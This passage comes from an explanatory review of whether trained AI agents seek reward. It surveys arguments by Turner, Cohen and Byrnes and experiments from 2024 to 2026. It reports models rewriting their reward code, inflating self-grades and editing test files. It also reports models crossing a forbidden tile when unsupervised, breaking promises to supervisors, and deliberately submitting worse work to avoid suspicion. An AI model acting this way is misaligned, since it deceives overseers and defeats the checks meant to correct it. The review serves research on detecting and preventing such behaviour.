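Part of the dispute is about which systems people will build. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes agents whose training stops from agents that never stop learning. In the first kind, learning and acting are separate, so reward can shape the agent without the agent pursuing it after deployment. Agents of the second kind, which include people, learn while they act. Turner's account fits the first kind best, and Cohen's video-game player belongs to the second.

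Turner suspects that whether an agent pursues reward depends mainly on how much of its computation consists of searching through possible plans while it acts. An agent that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward does have reward as its target, because someone programmed it that way. Cohen grants that his conclusion may never apply if everyone builds only short-sighted agents.

They also make different assumptions about what a system knows about its own training. In 2022, Turner argued that an agent has no concept of reward early in training, so training has no thoughts about reward to strengthen. He has since withdrawn this argument for language models. These models first learn to predict text, including many discussions of reward and machines that seek it. They already know the concept when reinforcement learning begins, and training could strengthen any reasoning that uses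 it. Turner adds that a model might learn the stereotype that clever AI systems chase reward, and act accordingly.

He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimiser by itself. He has said that to prove him wrong, a trained system would have to choose reward over task completion more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks, without instructions or demonstrations that encouraged it, and also try to influence the reward signal itself. Researchers have been measuring related behaviour in language models since 2024.

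*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training should favour reasoning about reward over habits that earn reward without it. In the model, more varied training tasks make reward-seeking more likely to win out. A plausible reason is that a habit of tidying floors earns nothing in a chess game, while working out what earns reward helps in both. Enough variety makes up for a very low starting probability of reward-seeking. When variety and starting probability are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line. With a hypothetical slope of −1, reward-seeking that started out ten times rarer would need ten times as much variety. Turner had raised the possibility that variety favours reward-seeking in 2022, but pointed out that varied training also selects for agents that simply do all the tasks. The toy model makes the idea precise but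 cannot show how often real networks reason about reward in the first place.

The effect of when an agent learns how its training works is harder to assess. Turner thinks that an agent that first comes to care about making diamonds, and only later learns how it is trained, might keep its original aim and could even stop its own learning to protect it. One critic doubted that the order matters much in deep networks. The critic argued that training moves a network through a region where its updates change little from one point to the next, so a given example has about the same effect early or late. The critic held this view with low confidence and thought it might be truer of language models than of reinforcement learning. The critic also made a point close to Cohen's, that no feedback can count against a model that correctly represents where the feedback comes from. Turner replied that reinforcement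 learning does not train a network to predict its rewards, so accuracy about them gives such a model no special advantage.

What the agent can see just before a reward may also matter. Steve Byrnes, who studies how AI might come to resemble the brain, contrasts two cases. In one, a machine gives you a cookie whenever there is a wispy cloud overhead. You come to want cookies but don't care about clouds, and you would open the machine if you could. In the other, a hidden experimenter uses a device to stimulate your brain's reward system whenever you look at a wispy cloud. You come to like looking at clouds, and you don't suddenly stop liking it when the experimenter tells you about the device. Designers who want the second result would have to keep the agent from seeing that a reward is coming.

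### Rewards that judge only behaviour

Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, argues that an agent can become deceptive without wanting reward. He calls a reward function behaviourist if it depends only on the agent's actions and the state of the world, not on what the agent is thinking. Nearly all reward functions in the research literature are behaviourist. Curiosity rewards are an exception, and Byrnes believes that human social instincts are another.

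His argument starts from the fact that people who judge behaviour will miss some of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the house robot breaks its owner's rules 100 times during training. The owner notices 80 of these and gives each a reward of −1. The other 20 save time and earn +1 each. On average, breaking a rule earns −0.6, so a robot that treats all rule-breaking alike learns to avoid it. But a more capable robot can discover that violations the owner would notice always earn −1, while the rest always earn +1. This finer distinction predicts reward perfectly, so learning shifts towards it.

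This robot does not have to think about reward, or even about getting caught. It only has to dislike rule-breaking that people would notice and be attracted to rule-breaking they would miss. So Turner could be right about what trained agents want, and the owner would still have a robot that deceives her. Setting traps does not solve the problem, because each trap that catches a capable agent teaches it more about which violations people notice.

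The main reply is that an agent may avoid experiences that would change its aims, just as a person who does not want to become a smoker may never try a cigarette. Byrnes takes this seriously but doubts that it is enough, because an agent learns what the rules are partly by breaking them, and flattery can turn into manipulation gradually, with no obvious point at which to stop. His argument is mainly about a future type of AI that learns similarly to the brain. He extends it to language models only if most of their competence comes from reinforcement learning rather than text. He supports the argument with reasoning, not experiments.

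Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants high reward in the current episode. It argues that anyone who finds such an AI plausible should also take seriously a wider family of similar motivations, which it calls fitness-seeking and which bring different risks. Whether trained agents pursue reward is therefore a less decisive question, because an agent could fail Turner's test for a reward optimiser and still have one of these other motivations.

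### A false reward reached by chance

None of these accounts of what an agent wants would stop a false reward from shaping it. Suppose the house robot goes to the shower with probability p and to the kitchen otherwise. As before, the kitchen's reading of 0.9 is correct and the shower's reading of 1 is false. If the policy has a single parameter that sets the log-odds of choosing the shower, the average policy-gradient update to that parameter is proportional to

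p · (1 − p) · (1 − 0.9)

This is positive for every p between 0 and 1. At p = 0.01 it is about 0.001, and at p = 0.5 it is 0.025. A robot that enters the shower once in a hundred trips therefore starts going there more often, slowly at first and then faster, until it almost never goes to the kitchen. The robot does not need a concept of reward for this to happen, and the Q-learning agents that settled on the corrupt tile had no such concept.

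If the robot never enters the shower, p is 0 and so is the update. Likewise, the robot that never touched its owner's button never received a reward for touching it. Turner's advice is to keep the button away from an agent until it can understand what pressing it would do. Designers can do this with a button because they know where it is, but they can't keep the robot away from water to protect against a sensor fault nobody has discovered. The robot has no reason to stay out of the shower either.

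By the time anyone explains the fault to the robot, the false reward may already have taught it to value showers. By Turner's reasoning, an agent that protects the aims it has acquired will protect this one too, even though its designers did not intend it.

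## Tests on language models, 2024 to 2026

Researchers can now use language models to test parts of the dispute over reward. The experiments differ in what the model altered. A model can raise its score by changing how it does the task, editing the code that computes the score, or falsifying the evidence the code reads. Similarly, a house robot could mop only the part of the floor its camera sees, rewrite the scoring program, or tape a picture of a clean floor over the lens.

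### Rewriting the reward function

In June 2024, Denison and colleagues published *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an early experiment in which language models altered their scoring code. The researchers trained the models on a series of environments that were increasingly easy to exploit, then tested them in new environments where they could rewrite their own reward function. Some models did so, in fewer than 1 percent of cases, although nobody had trained them to. The behaviour persisted after the researchers retrained the models not to game the environments and after they trained them to be harmless.

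A rate below 1 percent can still matter if training continues, as it did for the robot that at first entered the shower on one trip in a hundred.

Whether the result applies outside the experiment depends on the curriculum. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review of 19 studies published in 2024 and 2025, rates each study on whether it measures the property it claims to measure, covers all of that property, and carries over to other settings. The reviewers advised caution about Denison and colleagues' study on all three counts. They considered the curriculum artificial and thought such conditions might not arise naturally. Their verdict was "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not a probability. They chose studies partly for their influence, which they admit probably favours striking results.

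MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied what else a model learns when training rewards it for cheating. According to Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, rewarding overt cheating made models behave worse on prompts unlike those in training, because they learned to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task. This danger differs from tampering because the harm can appear where there is no score to alter. Inoculation prompting is a partial remedy. It adds a request for the cheating to the training prompt, so that cheating no longer violates the model's instructions. Højmark and colleagues note that models trained this way can still generalise badly.

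### Models that grade their own work

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, the model altered the score directly. The researchers trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three conditions:

- Control: the model did the task and received an external score as its reward.
- Honest: the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but its reward was still the external score.
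- Selfgrade: the model's own grade was its reward.

A short proof shows that an ideal agent under Selfgrade should inflate its grade whenever honest work earns less than 1 per step. Let γ, a number below 1, be the weight of each step relative to the one before. Giving itself a 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − γ). If honest work earns at most r per step, one honest step followed by the best possible future is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, which is positive when r is below 1.

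The tasks were single-digit arithmetic, judging whether a film review was positive, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds. On summaries, Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95, while its external score stayed at about 0.05. Under Control, the external score was about 0.20.

The average grade exceeded the external score by about 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest. Both conditions used the same prompts, so the extra 0.37 comes from the link between grade and reward. For film reviews, this inflation was only about 0.20 under Selfgrade. Under Honest, it was near zero or negative for both film reviews and arithmetic.

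The external score for the summaries was ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score low. Some of the 0.55 may therefore reflect a mismatch between the two scales rather than overconfidence.

Mistral still answered 75 percent of the arithmetic questions correctly under Selfgrade while inflating its grades. The researchers suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward. But correct answers earned no extra reward under Selfgrade, so Mistral may have just kept an ability that training did not penalize.

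The researchers also gave the models access to their reward channel, so the models did not have to find a way in. Ordinary learning could raise the grade even if the model had no concept of reward. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a training design than about models' goals. It supports keeping a model's self-assessment out of its reward.

### Tomatoes under a bucket

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of small environments with two reward functions each. The agent receives the visible reward, while a hidden performance function measures what the designers want. These correspond to observed and true reward in a CRMDP. Leike and colleagues call an environment a specification problem if the two functions differ and a robustness problem if they are identical. In a robustness problem, the difficulty comes from something else, such as a layout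 that changes after training.

In the tomato-watering task, the agent waters plants by walking over them, and each plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out at every step. The visible reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. The agent can step on a tile where it puts a bucket over its head, which makes every tomato look watered. This changes the evidence but not the tomatoes or the scoring rule. The false reading depends on where the agent stands, so this is sensory corruption.

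Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms on the suite. In the specification problems, both learned to earn high visible reward but scored poorly on the hidden performance measure. The researchers expected this, because an agent can't tell from the visible reward that the bucket doesn't water the tomatoes.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the suite to text and tested four language models on it without further training. Each model played 100 episodes of at most 50 steps. The table gives average scores for tomato watering, where the maximum is roughly 15 for the hidden score and 55 for the visible score.

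| Model | Hidden performance | Visible reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 3.64 | 10.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.41 | 13.26 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 3.78 | 7.78 |

Assuming an agent scores 55 by standing under the bucket for a whole episode, GPT-5-mini spent about 19 percent of its time there, calculated as (13.26 − 3.41)/(55 − 3.41). Qwen3-235B-Instruct apparently never used the bucket.

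The prompts gave the models the grid, their own symbol and the available moves. Çağatan and Zhao left out the goal so that the models would not recognise the task and imitate safe behaviour. A model that does not know it should water tomatoes might step on the bucket tile while exploring, so these scores are weak evidence that the models preferred the false reading.

Çağatan and Zhao tested the effect of stating the goal in only one environment, a boat race modelled on CoastRunners. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96 when they added an instruction to complete laps to the prompt. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without being given the goal, and they conclude that missing instructions were not the main problem. However, adding the instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models.

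They also trained smaller Qwen2.5 models on four of the environments, but not on tomato watering. In one of the four, Absent Supervisor, a short path to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. The hidden score always subtracts 30 for crossing it, but the visible reward does so only when a supervisor is present, in half of the episodes. For an agent that always crosses when unsupervised, the visible reward is therefore 0.5 × 30 = 15 higher on average than the hidden score.

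| Model | Visible reward | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no training on the task | 28 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training, two of three runs | about 25 | about 10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B after training | about 40 | about 25 |

All three gaps are close to 15, so all three models seem to have crossed nearly every time the supervisor was absent. The first two also lost a lot of visible reward, which suggests that they crossed whether or not the supervisor was present. The 14B model's visible reward was close to the maximum, so it must have been punished rarely. It seems to have learned to take the long way round only when the supervisor was present, although its training stopped before the results had settled.

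Before training, the Qwen2.5 models scored poorly on both measures and showed no such gap. Çağatan and Zhao blame the gap after training on a lack of exploration, because the models found the short path at once and kept to it. A longer memory of past moves, more precise credit for individual steps and prompts that encouraged exploration did not help. But crossing when unsupervised earns the most visible reward, so more exploration could not have closed the gap without information that the visible reward did not contain.

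### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When a grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does what its grader rewards. To tell the two kinds of model apart, Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs about the grader and measured the effect on behaviour. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. In their main tests, the models changed how they did the task but did not alter the scoring code or the evidence.

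Højmark and colleagues conveyed the grader's preference through synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model further on invented memos, articles and textbooks that treat a claim as true. They wrote about 4,600 documents for each claim. The documents describe what people or graders prefer but never show an AI system acting on those preferences, so the model cannot copy the behaviour. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt would not work well, because a capable model may recognise a test. GPT-5.5 recognised the test in one transcript and chose the style that users were said to prefer.

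Suppose the documents say that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in the programming language Python, over ordinary loops. If the model starts writing comprehensions, it may want to please the grader, or it may assume that users like them too. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite conflicts. For one copy, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. For the other, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

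gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Most comparisons used log-odds instead of percentages, because a rate already near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For the grader-pleasing version, the gap between the grader and users was 81 percentage points on short Python tasks. The method also identified the right authority in most other comparisons, except with the user-pleasing version, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four test sets. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already favoured the grader. Even so, the size of a single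 gap is harder to interpret than a change between two versions of a model.

They then examined four checkpoints (saved stages) of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They made 36 finetuned copies of each checkpoint, covering three features of coding style, six pairs of authorities and both directions of conflict. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training relative to that of users, leadership and a fictional EU law. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. Those gaps should have grown too if later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing documents.

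Another test put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to complete its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
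| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

For the late checkpoint, documents describing a grader that rewards completion left the rate of promise-breaking at 87 percent, close to the rate before any documents. Documents describing a grader that rewards honesty nearly ended the promise-breaking. This would be expected if the model already assumed that graders reward completion. The difference between early and late checkpoints also appeared in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

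Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with unit tests. Both had learned to alter the scoring code by editing the test files. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour rose after this training from 33 points to 86 for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents did not mention editing tests, which suggests that the training had taught a broader tendency than editing tests.

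These results are good evidence that some models act on beliefs about what earns reward. They do not show that the models meet Turner's test for a reward optimiser, because in the promise experiment the same behaviour completes the task and satisfies the grader, and the model does not try to influence the reward signal.

The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. Finetuning also creates a new model, so the researchers have to assume that it changed only the intended beliefs. They needed many attempts to find documents that worked, so a small gap in another model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. More capable models might notice an implanted belief and hide their usual behaviour.

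### Signs in models whose beliefs nobody changed

Højmark and colleagues also collected evidence from ordinary training and testing. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts. In up to a third of samples, they searched for the grader or read its code.

A model might not mention the grader in its written reasoning. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation had been affecting what the model did.

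Some models did more than reason about the grader. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. An agent that maximised only its score would not have submitted the worse solution. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In August 2026, METR reported that agents in the July incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, seemed to act mainly to understand their scorer.

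### Detecting false measurements

If a model can falsify the evidence, an overseer needs a way to tell real success from apparent success. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied cases in which an AI system manipulates several measurements at once to make a bad outcome look good.

The simplest dataset consists of short Python programs about a vault that starts with a diamond in it. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and its printed description. In one program, a robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and other code fakes the shine and the description. All three measurements are positive although the diamond is gone, so a majority vote among them would not reveal the theft.

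The detector learns from two sets of examples. In the trusted set, people understand the actions well enough to rule out tampering, so the measurements are correct. The untrusted set includes tampering, but the examples with tampering are not labeled. Of the untrusted training examples for the vault, 40 percent were real successes and 10 percent were fake ones, so one in five examples with entirely positive measurements was fake.

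Roger and colleagues trained language models to predict the measurements. To predict them well, a model may need to represent both whether the diamond is there and whether something has interfered with the sensors. The researchers looked for this information with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained one probe on cases where the measurements disagreed, which often indicates a failed attempt at tampering. They then used it to look for similar signs where all the measurements agreed.

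They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5. The results varied across the four datasets:

- On the vault programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines. The paper is inconsistent about how good they were: its discussion puts them well short of a detector trained on the true answers, while its summary table says that they came close.
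- On stories about an AI system that must make a profit and may deceive an auditor, the probe for signs of tampering did best but was far from perfect.
- On an artificial task about edited texts, the same probe clearly beat the baselines but did not match a detector trained on the true answers.
- On programs that might pass their tests without being correct, the simple baselines did better than the new techniques.

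The last dataset most resembles a problem that developers face, so its result is the most discouraging. But the probe had less information there, because failed tampering left no strong evidence. In all four datasets, the researchers constructed the false measurements themselves instead of training a model to produce them. The models they probed had at most 7 billion parameters.

The monitoring of Claude models in 2026 also used internal activity, but in much more capable systems. It was used to detect awareness of the grader. A model can be aware of its grader without falsifying anything, so an overseer cannot tell from that awareness whether a particular success is real.

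In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey the wider field and classify tampering with tests, logs and observation channels separately from exploiting a scorer's biases. They argue that fixed benchmarks are not enough to deal with reward hacking. The 2023 datasets have this limitation because their examples of tampering do not change in response to the detector. In REALab, an agent trained against a detector learned to evade it.
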